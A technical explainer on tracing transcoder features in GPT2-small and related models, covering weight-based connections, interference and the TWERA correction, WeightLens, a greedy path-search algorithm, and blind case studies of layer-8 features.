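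They began with a single prompt. The strongest paths ran through layer-10 transcoder features, which earlier features activated through head 1 of layer 9. This result agreed with the original study.

Next, they filled the template "The war lasted from 17YY to 17" with each of the 100 two-digit numbers and picked the layer-10 features whose activations varied most across the prompts. Variance is a sensible criterion because a feature with the same activation on all 100 prompts can't carry information about the year.

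For a layer-10 feature $j$ with encoder vector $e_j$ and a layer-0 feature $i$ with decoder vector $d_i$, the connection through the head is

$$c_{ij} = d_i \cdot \left( \left(W_{OV}^{(9,1)}\right)^{\top} e_j \right)$$

Computing this for all 24,576 layer-0 features requires no prompt. The features with the strongest connections had two-digit numbers among their top de-embedding tokens. Dunefsky and colleagues found this somewhat unexpected because only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary (about 0.2%) are two-digit numbers. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation.

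The head and the layer-10 features were first identified using prompts, so the circuit was not found from the weights alone. But the connections read from the weights hold for any text in which this head attends to one of those number features, while an analysis of prompts about wars could only have shown that number features matter in sentences about wars.

To see which years drive which layer-10 feature, Dunefsky and colleagues combined the two steps of the route. For each layer-10 feature $j$, they took the ten layer-0 features with the strongest connections and gave every year token $y$ the score

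$$S_j(y) = \sum_{i\ \text{in top ten}} c_{ij}\,(E_y \cdot e_i)$$

where $E_y$ is the token's embedding and $e_i$ is the encoder vector of layer-0 feature $i$. This is a simplification, since it leaves out the ReLU in layer 0. A token with a negative de-embedding score for feature $i$ would leave that feature at zero in the transcoder, but in the formula it counts against the total. The scores are therefore better for comparing years than for predicting activations.

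Dunefsky and colleagues also measured how much each layer-10 feature directly raises or lowers the model's output score for each year token. This is called direct logit attribution, and it uses the dot product of the feature's decoder vector with the vector that the output layer uses to score the token. Each of the three features with the highest variance promotes the years after those that drive it most and suppresses the years before them. They suggest that the whole layer-10 MLP works approximately this way, with a small set of features that each fire on a certain range of years and promote later ones.

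They also tested whether transcoder features describe the layer more compactly than neurons do. They ranked the 100 features and the 100 neurons with the highest variance. For each $k$ from 1 to 100, they kept only the top $k$ features or neurons and set the rest of the layer to zero. They scored each prompt by adding up the probabilities of years after YY and subtracting the probabilities of YY and earlier years, counting only the two-digit tokens. The score is 1 if all the probability is on correct years and −1 if all of it is on incorrect years.

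When fewer than 24 units were kept, features did better than neurons. A handful of features recovered most of the original model's performance, and it took many more neurons to reach the same level. Even the full transcoder didn't recover all of the original performance. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the transcoder has eight times as many features as the MLP layer has neurons. Ranking by variance might also suit features better than neurons.

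The transcoder's performance dropped sharply around the 24th feature. Dunefsky and colleagues traced the drop to tc10[5315], the feature with the 24th-highest variance, and also plotted the results without it. They suggest that tc10[5315] might hurt performance because it promotes all years about equally, while the top three features promote some years and suppress others.

That can't be the full explanation, because the test computes probabilities over the two-digit tokens alone, and adding the same amount to all their scores leaves those probabilities unchanged. The harm must come from the small differences between years, or from an indirect effect. The final LayerNorm might cause such an effect. If the feature adds a large vector to the stream, the rescaling shrinks the differences between years that the useful features created.

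### Interference

The greater-than analysis looked at one head and a few target features that the researchers already knew were relevant. A search over every connection in a model runs into a problem called interference. Ameisen and colleagues, who call these connections virtual weights, point out that all of a model's features interact through the same residual stream, so practically every pair has some connection. Even two features that never fire together can have a large connection, though it never affects what the model does.

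Some of this follows from geometry. In a space of 768 dimensions, at most 768 directions can be perpendicular to one another, but a GPT2-small transcoder has 24,576 decoder vectors. If these pointed in random directions, their cosine similarity with a given encoder vector would typically be about 0.04 in size, but the largest would be around 0.15, and the feature with that similarity would rank first in the pullback by chance. Training tends to remove accidental connections that hurt the model's predictions, but not those between features that never fire together, because these don't affect any prediction.

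One feature in Ameisen and colleagues' 18-layer model promotes the names of games. Many of the features with the largest virtual weights to it were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games. A few made sense, including one for ultimate frisbee and another that also promotes game names.

Their correction uses data on which features fire together. Let $V_{ij}$ be the virtual weight from an earlier feature $i$ to a later feature $j$, and let $a_i$ and $a_j$ be their activations. The simplest version averages the attribution over many tokens, counting only those where the later feature is active:

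$$V_{ij}^{\text{ERA}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}(a_j > 0)\,a_i\right] V_{ij}$$

ERA stands for expected residual attribution. Weak activations often have little to do with a feature's main meaning, so Ameisen and colleagues prefer a version that gives more weight to tokens where the later feature is strongly active. They call it target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j\,a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

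The fraction is the average activation of the earlier feature, weighted by the activation of the later one. In this made-up example, the later feature has the same activation whenever it fires:

| Earlier feature | Virtual weight | Average activation when the later feature fires | TWERA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0.1 | 30 | 3 |

Feature A has by far the largest weight, but that weight is pure interference, which TWERA removes. When Ameisen and colleagues re-sorted the game-name feature's connections by TWERA, many more were interpretable. The frisbee feature and the other game-name feature stayed near the top, while many unrelated features disappeared.

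Feature C illustrates a weakness of TWERA that the paper itself reports. Many connections with extremely small virtual weights get high TWERA values, so the method reorders connections as well as filtering out interference, and the new order depends heavily on which text supplied the statistics. TWERA also handles inhibition poorly. If one feature reliably switches another off, the two are rarely active together, so the correction can discard the strongest inhibitors along with the interference.

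Both formulas also cover only connections within one position, which is a more serious limitation for tracing back to earlier tokens. Ameisen and colleagues note that connections through attention heads can be written as virtual weights, but that these are harder to analyse because their effect on a prompt depends on the attention pattern as well as on the earlier feature's activation. TWERA as defined would not have found the number features in the greater-than circuit, because they act from an earlier position.

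Ameisen and colleagues' other remedy is to study only features active in a narrow domain. They ran 10,000 addition prompts, covering every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, and kept the features active on at least ten of them. In the 18-layer model, this left 2,931 features. Most of the connections among these features made sense as steps in addition, without any correction for co-activation. However, the resulting map describes only addition.

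Ignoring small weights doesn't solve the problem. When researchers removed individual virtual weights from a trained transformer and measured the change in its prediction loss, they found helpful and harmful weights at every size. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, describe interference as a central obstacle to understanding a model's circuits across all inputs. They say their group studied attribution graphs, which are limited to features that are active on one prompt, mainly to avoid interference.

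### Describing features without a dataset

Despite interference, the largest connections are often informative enough to label a feature automatically. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) introduced WeightLens, which labels transcoder features with the tokens that drive them. They object to TWERA because it depends on a dataset, and use two other safeguards against interference.

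WeightLens works through the model from the first layer to the last. For each feature, it computes the de-embedding and keeps only tokens whose scores are at least 4 standard deviations from the mean in GPT-2, or 4.5 in the other two models. It also finds features in earlier layers whose connections to this feature are outliers, using a threshold of 3 standard deviations, and adds the tokens that already describe those earlier features to the candidates. Finally, it runs each candidate token through the model on its own and discards any that don't activate the feature.

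A de-embedding can fail completely for a late feature while a pullback to an earlier feature gives the right answer. For example, one feature in layer 20 of Google's Gemma-2-2B fires on variants of the word "all". The top tokens in its de-embedding are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", and none of them activates it. But its strongest upstream connections include a layer-18 feature whose de-embedding gives "All", "all" and "ALL". That feature was also one of the two largest contributors to the layer-20 feature's activation on the prompt "The team completed all".

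WeightLens found at least one valid token for 58.8% of the transcoder features in GPT2-small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. In Gemma and Llama the proportion fell in the middle layers, where many features depend on context.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared the descriptions for Gemma with standard ones, which a language model writes after reading the texts that activate a feature most. Another language model helped score both. The WeightLens descriptions generally scored higher on clarity, which measures whether a model can use the description to write new text that activates the feature. They scored lower on purity, which measures whether the feature activates only on text that fits the description. One would expect this pattern if many of the features also respond to contexts that a list of tokens can't express.

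Testing tokens in isolation also discards some real connections. A layer-3 feature in Gemma fires on Python code that draws plots, and a layer-2 feature for words like "plots" and "plotted" has a strong connection to it. But those words don't activate the layer-3 feature on their own, so WeightLens rejects them. It keeps "receptor", which activates the feature on its own and often appears in the texts that activate it strongly. We can't tell from the weights and the single-token test whether the rejected connection is interference or works only when the surrounding text is code. Golimblevskaia and colleagues conclude that settling such cases requires analyzing real prompts.

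## Searching for the strongest paths on one prompt

Even on a single prompt, where most features are inactive, there are far too many paths to list. Nine attention layers and eight MLP layers separate the citation feature in layer 8 of GPT2-small from the token embeddings. At each attention layer, a path has 13 options: it can go through one of 12 heads or bypass the layer. If about 40 features are active in each transcoder (a guess based on the 44 in Pythia-410M), a path has 41 options at each MLP layer, including the bypass. That gives $13^9 \times 41^8$ routes, or about $8 \times 10^{22}$, before counting which position each head reads. Each further layer would multiply the number by more than 500.

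A gradient adds up all these routes in one backward pass, but it doesn't show which ones matter. To find individual routes, Dunefsky and colleagues use a greedy search. It starts at the target feature, extends paths backwards one component at a time, and keeps only the $N$ highest-scoring paths after each round. (Ameisen and colleagues instead compute an attribution graph as a whole and prune it afterwards.)

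A single step back has thousands of candidates. A feature in layer 8 can receive input from 108 heads, 12 in each of layers 0 to 8, and each head can attend to any position up to the feature's own. At position 37, counting from zero, that makes 38 source positions and 4,104 combinations of head and position. The transcoders in the eight lower layers have 196,608 features in total, but inactive features score zero. With 40 active per layer, 320 are left. The token's own embedding brings the total to 4,425 candidates.

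### The search, step by step

The search takes a prompt, a target vector with its layer, position and activation, the number of paths to keep, $N$, and the number of rounds, $L$. The target is usually a transcoder feature's encoder vector, but it can be any direction in the residual stream, including a pullback through a head. Each path is a list of entries, each with a vector, a layer, a position and an attribution. The search starts with one path, whose only entry is the target.

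1. Run the model once on the prompt and store all its activations. Every later step uses these stored values, so no further runs are necessary.
2. Take a path and look at its last entry. Call its vector $v'$, its layer $l'$ and its position $t'$.
3. Score each transcoder feature $i$ in a lower layer at position $t'$. Its attribution is $z_i\,(v' \cdot d_i)$, and its new vector is $(v' \cdot d_i)\,e_i$.
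4. Score each head in a lower layer, separately for each source position $s \le t'$. The new vector is $v = A_{t',s}\,W_{OV}^{\top}\,v'$, and the attribution is $v \cdot x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,s)}$.
5. Score the embedding at position $t'$, which is $v' \cdot x_{\text{pre}}^{(0,t')}$. Its new vector is zero, because a path ends there.
6. Keep the $N$ candidates with the highest attributions, and make a new path from each by adding it to the end of the current one.
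7. Do the same for every other path in the working set. Pool all the new paths and keep only the $N$ whose last entries have the highest attributions.
8. Add these $N$ paths to the output. They also become the working set for the next round.

After $L$ rounds, the output contains paths of every length from two to $L+1$ entries. A path can therefore appear in the output even if none of its extensions survived the next round.

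Only step 4 changes the position. After a path goes through a head that reads position 31, its next candidates are the features at position 31, the heads that feed position 31, and the embedding there.

Ties aside, the cut in step 6 only saves memory and never affects the result. If a candidate isn't in the top $N$ for its own path, at least $N$ others from that path score higher, so it couldn't survive the cut in step 7 anyway. The cut in step 7 determines which paths survive, and all $N$ can be extensions of a single path.

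The published pseudocode for the search leaves out the LayerNorm scales for clarity, so an implementation still has to multiply each vector by the right scale. Its entries don't record which head or feature they came from, although the merging step requires this information. When computing an attention weight, the pseudocode takes the destination's stream from layer $l'$, but the head reads that stream in its own layer, as in the paper's main formula. The loop also extends a finished path with another embedding entry that scores zero, which an implementation can skip.

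### Heads in the target's own layer

The condition for heads in step 4 is a larger problem. The pseudocode accepts only heads in layers strictly below $l'$, which suits the Pythia models but not GPT2-small. In GPT2-small, a transcoder feature in layer 8 also receives input from the 12 heads of layer 8, so the printed condition would include only 96 of the 108 heads.

Dunefsky and colleagues clearly didn't apply it this way in their own case studies. For the feature tc8[479], one of the paths they examined was

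tc8[479]@64 ← attn8[5]@62 ← tc7[10719]@62

where attn8[5]@62 stands for head 5 of layer 8 reading position 62. They list an attribution of 8.1 for the head, on a prompt where the feature's activation was above 10. Other layer-8 heads appear in their studies of layer-8 features too. The condition in the pseudocode therefore seems to be a simplification or a slip, and it would have hidden one of the largest contributions in this study.

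In GPT2-small, which heads the search should consider depends on where the path currently ends. If it ends at a transcoder feature in layer $l'$, the search should consider heads in layers up to and including $l'$. If it ends at a head in layer $l'$, the search should consider only lower layers, since heads in the same layer run in parallel and can't feed one another.

### A run on the small example

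The three-dimensional example from earlier is small enough to search by hand. Suppose that the transcoder feature on token A is in layer 0, that the head and the target are both in layer 1, and that the stream of $(1, 0.5, 0)$ at the target's position is just its token's embedding. With $N = 2$ and $L = 3$, and with the corrected rule for heads, the search goes as follows:

| Round | Path | Attribution | Kept? |
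| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | target ← head reading A | 6 | yes |
| 1 | target ← own embedding | 2 | yes |
| 1 | target ← head reading B | 0 | no |
| 2 | target ← head reading A ← feature at A | 4.5 | yes |
| 2 | target ← head reading A ← embedding of A | 1.5 | yes |
| 3 | target ← head reading A ← feature at A ← embedding of A | 6 | yes |

The path in round 3 has a larger attribution than the path it extends, because the feature's bias contributes $-1.5$ and the embedding's contribution has to offset that. So attributions don't always shrink as a path gets longer.

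With the condition as printed, the search would have excluded the head because it is in the same layer as the target. It would have returned only the path from the target's own embedding, with an attribution of 2, and missed token A.

### Merging the paths into a graph

Many of the paths begin with the same steps, so a second algorithm merges them into one graph, in which each head, feature or embedding is a node and each link between two of them is an edge. Simply adding up a node's attributions over all the paths that contain it would count the same influence several times.

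Take these three paths from the example:

1. target ← head reading A (6)
2. target ← head reading A ← feature at A (4.5)
3. target ← head reading A ← embedding of A (1.5)

The head appears in all three paths, so adding up its attributions gives 18, although the target's whole activation is only 7. The second and third paths break down the 6 already attributed to the head in the first path, so they don't represent additional influence.

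To avoid this, the algorithm records every *prefix* it reaches, where a prefix is the part of a path from the target up to some entry. The first time it reaches a prefix, it adds the attribution of the prefix's last entry to that entry's node and to the edge leading from that node towards the target. If the prefix comes up again, the algorithm skips it. In the example, the first path adds 6 to the head. The second path repeats the prefix "target ← head reading A", so the algorithm skips that prefix and then adds 4.5 to the feature. The third path likewise adds 1.5 to the embedding of A. The head ends up with 6, which matches the sum of its two incoming edges.

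Contributions from two distinct routes to the same node should still add up. The path from round 3 reaches A's embedding through the feature instead of directly from the head, so its prefix is new and it adds 6. The embedding's node then totals 7.5, the same as with an ordinary gradient, but the graph records the two routes as separate edges of 1.5 and 6.

If the transcoders were perfect and the graph contained every path and bias, each node's attribution would equal the sum of its incoming edges. The greedy search omits some paths and all biases. In the example, the feature has an attribution of 4.5 but an incoming edge of 6, because the search doesn't score biases. Dunefsky and colleagues suggest adding *error nodes* to represent whatever is missing, an idea they take from Marks and colleagues' earlier work on circuits of SAE features.

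A large value at an error node could come from a poor transcoder or from the many small paths that the search dropped. It helps to calculate the biases' contribution separately, which is easy because the biases are known exactly. The transcoder error's contribution is also easy to calculate if the stored activations include the MLP outputs. The remainder comes from the missing paths.

### Choosing N and L

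The paper has no recommended values for $N$ or $L$, but the search takes little enough compute to try several. With $N = 20$ and $L = 4$, the first round extends one path and each of the other three extends at most 20, for a total of at most 61 extensions. At 4,425 candidates each, that is under 270,000 attributions, and the output has at most 80 paths. The compute needed grows in proportion to $N$ and $L$, whereas the number of possible paths grows exponentially with depth. All the GPT2-small case studies fit in 6 GB of GPU memory.

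$L$ determines how far back a path can go. A path from the target through one head and one transcoder feature to an embedding takes three rounds. If the opening parenthesis of a citation activates a feature at its own position, which affects the surname's position through one head and then the semicolon's through a second, tracing back to the parenthesis's embedding takes four rounds. The longest possible path from a layer-8 feature alternates between heads and features down through the layers and takes 18 rounds. A larger $L$ only adds paths to the output, so setting it too high does little harm.

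$N$ behaves differently, because raising it can also remove paths. Suppose candidates $a$ and $b$ score 10 and 9 in the first round. With $N = 1$, the search keeps only $a$, and its best extension, which scores 1, appears in the output. With $N = 2$, the search keeps $b$ as well. If $b$ has extensions scoring 5 and 4, these take both places in the second round, and the extension of $a$ is dropped. A path that appears at several values of $N$ therefore deserves more trust than one that appears and disappears as $N$ changes.

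A rough check on $N$ is to compare the total attribution of the paths kept in the first round with the target's activation minus its bias. In the small example, the two kept paths add up to 8, and the activation minus the bias is $7 - (-1) = 8$, so nothing is missing. If the total on a real prompt is only half the expected value, $N$ is probably too small. The total can also be too high, because the search ranks by signed attribution and tends to leave out negative contributions. The total should include only one round at a time, since later paths break down the same influence further.

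### Bringing contextual paths into view

Often the top of the list contains only paths from the feature's own token. This is expected for a feature like the citation one, which activates on semicolons, but these paths don't show what the earlier tokens contributed. To see that, one can filter them out and look at the remaining paths.

Dunefsky and colleagues searched for the strongest paths to tc8[1447], which turned out to be a simple detector for the word "All". On one prompt, every path in the initial list came from the final token, and the largest attribution was 3.5, from tc7[10932]. After they filtered out the features at that token, the largest remaining attribution was 0.23. They concluded that context probably mattered little for this feature. It is important to keep the unfiltered scores, because without the 3.5 for comparison, a reader could not tell that 0.23 was relatively small.

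On a second prompt for the citation feature, the semicolon feature tc0[9188] again appeared near the top. They already had a hypothesis about its role, so they excluded it. The leading features were then one for opening parentheses at position 39 and one for years at position 46. They also filtered by position for a feature that activates on "caught", looking for paths through "was" in "He was caught", and found a contribution through head 0 of layer 1.

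Two choices affect what such a filter can find. If it only removes paths from the finished output, it can't bring back contextual paths that the search has already dropped. Excluding the unwanted candidates before the cuts, or running the search with a much larger $N$, gives weaker contextual paths a chance. The filter should also look at the whole path. A path that starts with a feature at the target's own position can still go through a head further back, as in this made-up case:

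target@37 ← feature at 37 ← head reading 31 ← embedding at 31

Excluding every path whose first step stays at position 37 would throw this one away, even though it leads to an earlier token.

### Where to stop

A path has certainly reached a token when it ends at an embedding. A head in layer 0 is almost as good, since the stream it reads contains only embeddings. Lorenzo Ruggeri gives a small example in *Circuit Tracing: An in-depth explanation about creating interpretability circuits*, a blog post that walks through the search. In a two-layer transformer he trained on children's stories, feature 1932 of layer 1 activates on "a" in "Once upon a time". The search led back to feature 2915 of layer 0, and from there to head 3 reading position 0 and head 2 reading position 1. Nothing comes before a layer-0 feature except the heads of its own layer and the embeddings, so these must be layer-0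 heads, and the tokens they read are "Once" and "upon". (Here too, the search must have included heads in the same layer as the feature.)

Stopping at a feature in the middle of the model saves effort, and it can be reasonable if the feature's input-independent connections all point to the same thing. In the path to tc8[479] above, Dunefsky and colleagues stopped at tc7[10719]@62. Its strongest connections from layer 0 were to features for "estimated" and "estimate", so they guessed from the weights that the token at position 62 was one of these words. The search itself had shown only that tc7[10719] was active there and contributed through the head.

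They had to stop many of their studies early because they did not allow themselves to look at which layer-0 features were active. Those activations reveal so much about the prompt that seeing them would have made it too easy to guess what the target feature responds to. Without this restriction, it is better to continue whenever the mid-layer feature might depend on context or its strongest connections don't form a clear pattern.

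A convenient way to continue is to start a new search with the mid-layer feature as the target. At a transcoder feature, the new vector is a multiple of the feature's encoder vector, so if that multiple is positive, the candidates come out in the same order as before. But all $N$ places now go to this feature's inputs instead of being shared with every other path. Multiplying the new scores by $v' \cdot d_i$ converts them into contributions to the original target.

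### Keeping the inhibitors

The search ranks candidates by signed attribution, so a feature that strongly suppresses the target ends up at the bottom of the list. One researcher used a different rule to trace a three-layer, 600,000-parameter transformer that predicts legal Othello moves on a six-by-six board. Starting from the output for the corner square A1, he kept the most positive and the most negative input at each MLP and LayerNorm node, and the top two inputs at each attention node.

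Some features in this tree counted towards A1 being a legal move because of patterns such as an empty A1 next to an opponent's piece, with one of the player's own pieces beyond it. Others counted against it because A1 was already occupied. When he followed the link with the largest absolute value at each step, the first feature he reached was an inhibitor, which activated on boards where A1 was legal but lowered the model's score for A1. He suspected that it helps to spread the probability evenly over all the legal moves. Ranking by signed score would have put this feature last.

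The two methods also differ in ways other than their treatment of signs. The Othello tree uses only the weights, with normalised vectors and no activations, so it shows which features could matter, and interference can affect its results. It also has no overall limit on the number of paths. Keeping two inputs at every node doubles the number of branches at each step, giving 64 after six steps and over 250,000 after 18.

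The greedy search could adopt the useful part of this rule by keeping the $N/2$ most positive and the $N/2$ most negative paths in each round, or by ranking all paths by absolute value. Keeping the two signs separate guarantees that inhibitors appear, but it reserves half the places for them even on prompts where inhibition hardly matters. Ranking by absolute value avoids this, though a few very strong positive paths could again fill the whole list.

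## Working back from a feature to the earlier tokens behind it

A path search lists the features and heads that mattered on a prompt, and the weights suggest what each one responds to. Dunefsky and colleagues ran nine *blind case studies* to test whether this is enough to explain an unfamiliar feature. In each, they picked a random feature from the layer-8 transcoder of GPT2-small, traced what activated it on one or more prompts, and wrote down a hypothesis about the feature before reading the prompts.

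Starting with the texts that activate the feature most would have been quicker, but it raised two worries. An analyst who has just read a page of citations will tend to look for paths that lead to citations and overlook the rest. And if the method is faulty and produces spurious paths, an analyst who already knows the answer will ignore them and overrate the method.

### The rules

- The analyst may not see the tokens in any prompt, and refers to prompts and positions only by number.
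- The analyst may run the model on the prompts and use the resulting activations and paths.
- The analyst may use anything computed from the weights alone, including de-embeddings.

These rules leave a large loophole in layer 0, where most features respond to a single token. An analyst who knows which features are active at a position can look up their de-embeddings and often identify the token there. Doing this at every position would reconstruct large parts of the prompt without any tracing.

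In seven of the nine studies, Dunefsky and colleagues closed the loophole by also banning all information about which layer-0 features were active on the prompt. (The paper's main text gives six *restricted* studies out of eight, but its results table lists seven out of nine.) The analyst could still use the weights to see which layer-0 features would drive a later feature, but couldn't check whether they were active.

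### The citation feature

The study of tc8[355], the citation feature, was one of the two without the extra restriction. The feature's activation exceeded 11 on only 11 of 12,800 prompts. Dunefsky and colleagues started with prompt 5701, where the activation reached 11.91 at position 37. The search found contributions from positions 31, 35, 36 and 37.

| Position | Contributing on this prompt | What the weights show | Conclusion |
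| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 37 | tc0[16632], tc0[9188], tc6[11831] | The top tokens of both layer-0 features are variants of the semicolon. The same two features have the strongest layer-0 connections to tc6[11831]. | A semicolon |
| 36 | tc0[13196] | Its top tokens are years such as 1973 and 1967. | A year |
| 35 | tc6[21046] | Its strongest layer-0 connections are to two surname features. | Part of a surname |
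| 31 | tc0[10109] | Its top token is an opening parenthesis. | An opening parenthesis |

The analysts needed both kinds of evidence. The prompt gave them feature numbers without meanings, and the weights gave meanings for thousands of features without showing which ones mattered here. Together they suggested semicolons in parenthetical citations, like the one in "(Vaswani et al. 2017; Elhage et al. 2021)".

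The two most notable heads were head 6 of layer 5, reading position 36, and head 7 of layer 7, reading position 35. The year contributed through the layer-5 head. (The paper's appendix lists it under the layer-7 head, which is impossible because the stream at position 35 can't contain anything from position 36.) The opening parenthesis, tc0[12584]@32 (a feature for "P"), and tc0[7659]@34 (a feature for "ck") contributed through the layer-7 head.

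They repeated the analysis on prompt 6063, where the feature was active at position 47. This search also led to a semicolon, an opening parenthesis and a year, but this time head 9 of layer 2 passed on the year. A circuit drawn from one prompt would therefore have included only one of the heads that can do this.

They also traced head 6 of layer 5 on the second prompt back to three layer-0 features at position 11, 36 tokens before the semicolon. The de-embeddings were mixed, with some closing parentheses, but the top tokens of tc0[4205] included "Accessed", "Neuroscience" and "Springer", a scientific publisher. This fitted the citation hypothesis, so they ended the blind part of the study.

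The texts that activated the feature most all contained semicolons in citations. Prompt 5701 contained "lesions (Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". Another top example was "Res. 15, 241–247; 1978)", where the semicolon follows page numbers and precedes the year. The traced pattern of parenthesis, surname and year is therefore only one of the patterns that activate the feature. The team also noticed that the feature seemed to activate more weakly on semicolons in ordinary parentheses, which they might have discovered by tracing some weaker examples.

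The revealed text also shows that the conclusion about position 35 was slightly off. If the parenthesis is at 31, "P" at 32, "ck" at 34, the year at 36 and the semicolon at 37, then position 35 must hold the comma after "Poeck". A surname feature can be active on a comma because heads in earlier layers have already copied the name there. Dunefsky and colleagues were puzzled that many top examples had a comma before the year, although their analysis never found a comma feature. Removing the comma barely changed the activation. At least on this prompt, the comma's position mattered because the model had stored information about the name there.

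This study also shows how much of the input text can be inferred from layer-0 features. These features were enough to identify five of the seven tokens from the parenthesis to the semicolon before anyone looked at the text.

### A feature that needs no context

The study of tc8[1447] was the simplest of the restricted studies. On prompt 3067, the largest contributions came from tc7[10932], at 3.5, and then tc6[8713], both at the feature's own position. Their strongest layer-0 connections were to features for "All", in one case with a space in front. The largest contribution from context was 0.23. A second prompt led to the same two features, and the top examples confirmed that tc8[1447] is a single-token feature, strongest on "All" and weaker on "all".

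The comparison between 0.23 and 3.5 is a little weaker than it looks, because each is the largest single contribution of its kind. Fifty contextual contributions of 0.1 would add up to more than 3.5. A safer test would compare the total contribution from the feature's own position with the total from all earlier positions, including negative ones.

### A feature that depends on several earlier tokens

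For tc8[6569], the strongest contributions from the current token again came through features with clear connections. On prompt 755, tc7[17738] was connected to layer-0 features for "interview" and "interviewed", and tc3[11401] was also connected to one for "spoke". This left open whether the text used "interview" as a noun or a verb, so Dunefsky and colleagues turned to the earlier tokens. They went on to trace two more prompts, where several of the same heads appeared:

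| Head | Prompt 755, target at 122 | Prompt 1777, target at 53 | Prompt 10179, target at 90 | Strong layer-0 connections through the head |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 2, head 2 | reads 120 | reads 51 | reads 88 | "In" |
| Layer 4, head 9 | reads 119 | reads 50 | not examined | "allegations", "allegedly", "reportedly" |
| Layer 8, head 9 | not examined | reads 16 | reads 86 | "election" |

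On all three prompts, the layer-2 head read from the token two positions before the target, as expected for "in an interview". The final hypothesis was that the feature activates on phrases like "told" or "said in an interview". The top examples matched this hypothesis, with no notable exceptions.

The repeated connections in the last column are weaker evidence than they seem. A pullback through a given head depends only on the weights, so once the layer-2 head had led to "In" on one prompt, it had to lead there on the others. The additional prompts showed that the same head contributed from the same distance. The mid-layer features were better evidence about the words, because the analysts knew these features were active. On prompt 755, two of the three layer-0 features listed for tc2[5264]@119 were for "said". On prompt 10179, tc6[20291]@86 was connected to a feature for "told".

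### A wrong hypothesis from a correct trace

Contributions to tc8[479] came through many heads from many earlier positions. On prompt 3511, one path led to a feature connected to "estimated" and "estimate", and others suggested words for quantities and the word "be". On prompt 668, the connections suggested "with", "a" and "estimated", followed by something like "length". On prompt 7589, they suggested "with an estimated annual revenue". Dunefsky and colleagues therefore guessed that the feature activates on phrases like "with a total estimated...".

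Many of the strongest examples matched this, but a lot of the weaker ones were quite different. They concluded that tc8[479] is a *local context feature*, which responds to a kind of passage more than to a fixed phrase. In hindsight, they thought the heavy involvement of attention heads might have been a clue.

The trace seems to have found something real about those prompts, since the phrase did appear in strong examples, but it was a mistake to generalise from them. The feature's activation exceeded 10 on only six of the 12,800 prompts, and such a small group may well have more in common with one another than with everything else that activates the feature. Tracing a few prompts with weak activations could have shown that the hypothesis was wrong, while tracing more strong examples would only have reinforced it.

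### Why pullbacks through attention were hard to read

Pulling a target back through an attention head can lead to features that are harder to interpret than the transcoder features active at the same position. The trace of tc8[479] contains the clearest examples. At position 121 of prompt 668, the pullback through head 5 of layer 8 led to layer-0 features for "airport", "pired", "total" and "resulted". The information at that position made more sense to the analysts when they looked at tc4[18899], an active transcoder feature whose strongest connections included a feature for "estimated".

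Dunefsky and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it may come from how the direction being traced is computed at each step. At a transcoder feature, the trace continues with that feature's encoder vector, which comes from training that favours a small number of active features. At a head, it continues with whatever direction the OV matrix produces, and nothing in training requires that direction to represent a single concept. It may combine several things the head can copy, including some from positions that the head would never attend to.

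Depth probably matters too. A layer-8 head reads a stream to which eight layers have already added their outputs. Comparing its pullback with layer-0 features skips the layers in between, so it can miss a concept that the model only forms in layer 4 or 5. The examples partly fit this explanation. Heads in layers 1 and 2 usually gave readable lists, such as punctuation or "In". But a layer-3 pullback was uninformative in the study of tc8[479], while a layer-8 pullback pointed clearly to elections in the interview study.

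When a pullback through a head gives an unclear list, it makes sense to look for active transcoder features at the position the head reads and continue the trace from those. This was allowed even in the restricted studies for features above layer 0.

### The tally

Dunefsky and colleagues counted five successes, two near successes and two failures:

| Feature | Hypothesis | What the examples showed | Verdict |
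| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 355 (unrestricted) | Semicolons in academic citations | The same | Success |
| 1447 | The token "All" | The same | Success |
| 6569 | "told/said in an interview" | The same | Success |
| 4911 | "though" or "although" at the start of a clause | The same | Success |
| 6414 | Largely uninterpretable, sometimes Cyrillic text | The same | Success |
| 235 (unrestricted) | Past-tense synonyms of "to catch" | Forms of "caught" | Mostly a success |
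| 2725 | Not offering or providing things, perhaps in legal language | Not offering or providing things in general | Mostly a success |
| 479 | "with a total estimated..." | A local context feature | Failure |
| 9030 | "biology" as a subject of study | Various subjects, including chemistry and economics | Failure |

The best evidence here is how specific some of the hypotheses were. An analyst who can't see the text is very unlikely to guess "semicolons in academic citations" by luck, so even one such result shows that a trace can recover information about what activates a feature, including what comes earlier in the text.

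The success rate is much less certain. With five successes out of nine, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 21% to 86%, assuming the verdicts are right. The people who made the hypotheses also judged them, and some verdicts could have gone the other way. They counted feature 6414 as a success even though the hypothesis was mostly that it had no clear meaning. "Biology" is one of the subjects that activate feature 9030, so that hypothesis was arguably as close as the one for feature 235, but they counted it as a failure.

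The sample of nine features is even smaller as a test of tracing through attention, since some features, like 1447, needed little or no context. All nine come from one layer of one small model, and nobody compared the results with a simpler method, such as guessing from the features active at the final position alone. Dunefsky and colleagues acknowledge that a more systematic analysis would have strengthened their results.

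### Automating the search for context

Such an analysis would need a method that doesn't take an expert's time for every feature. CircuitLens, which Golimblevskaia and colleagues introduced alongside WeightLens, automates much of the work. Unlike the blind studies, it uses the text openly, and its aim is to describe features that depend on context. For each feature, it does the following:

1. It samples 100 texts from the whole range of the feature's activations, using 20 bins so that rare strong activations still appear.
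2. For each text, it scores every combination of head and source position with the attribution formula for heads, and keeps only the outliers. It then masks all tokens except these and the one where the feature activates.
3. It groups texts in which similar components drove the feature. Each text has a list of contributing features and heads, with the distance back that each head reads. The similarity of two texts is the number of entries their lists share divided by the number of different entries in both lists combined.
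4. A language model describes each group from the masked texts, then combines the descriptions into one.

Step 1 guards against the mistake made in tracing tc8[479], where every prompt came from the top of the feature's activation range. Step 3 would pick up patterns like the head that always attended to the token two positions before "interview".

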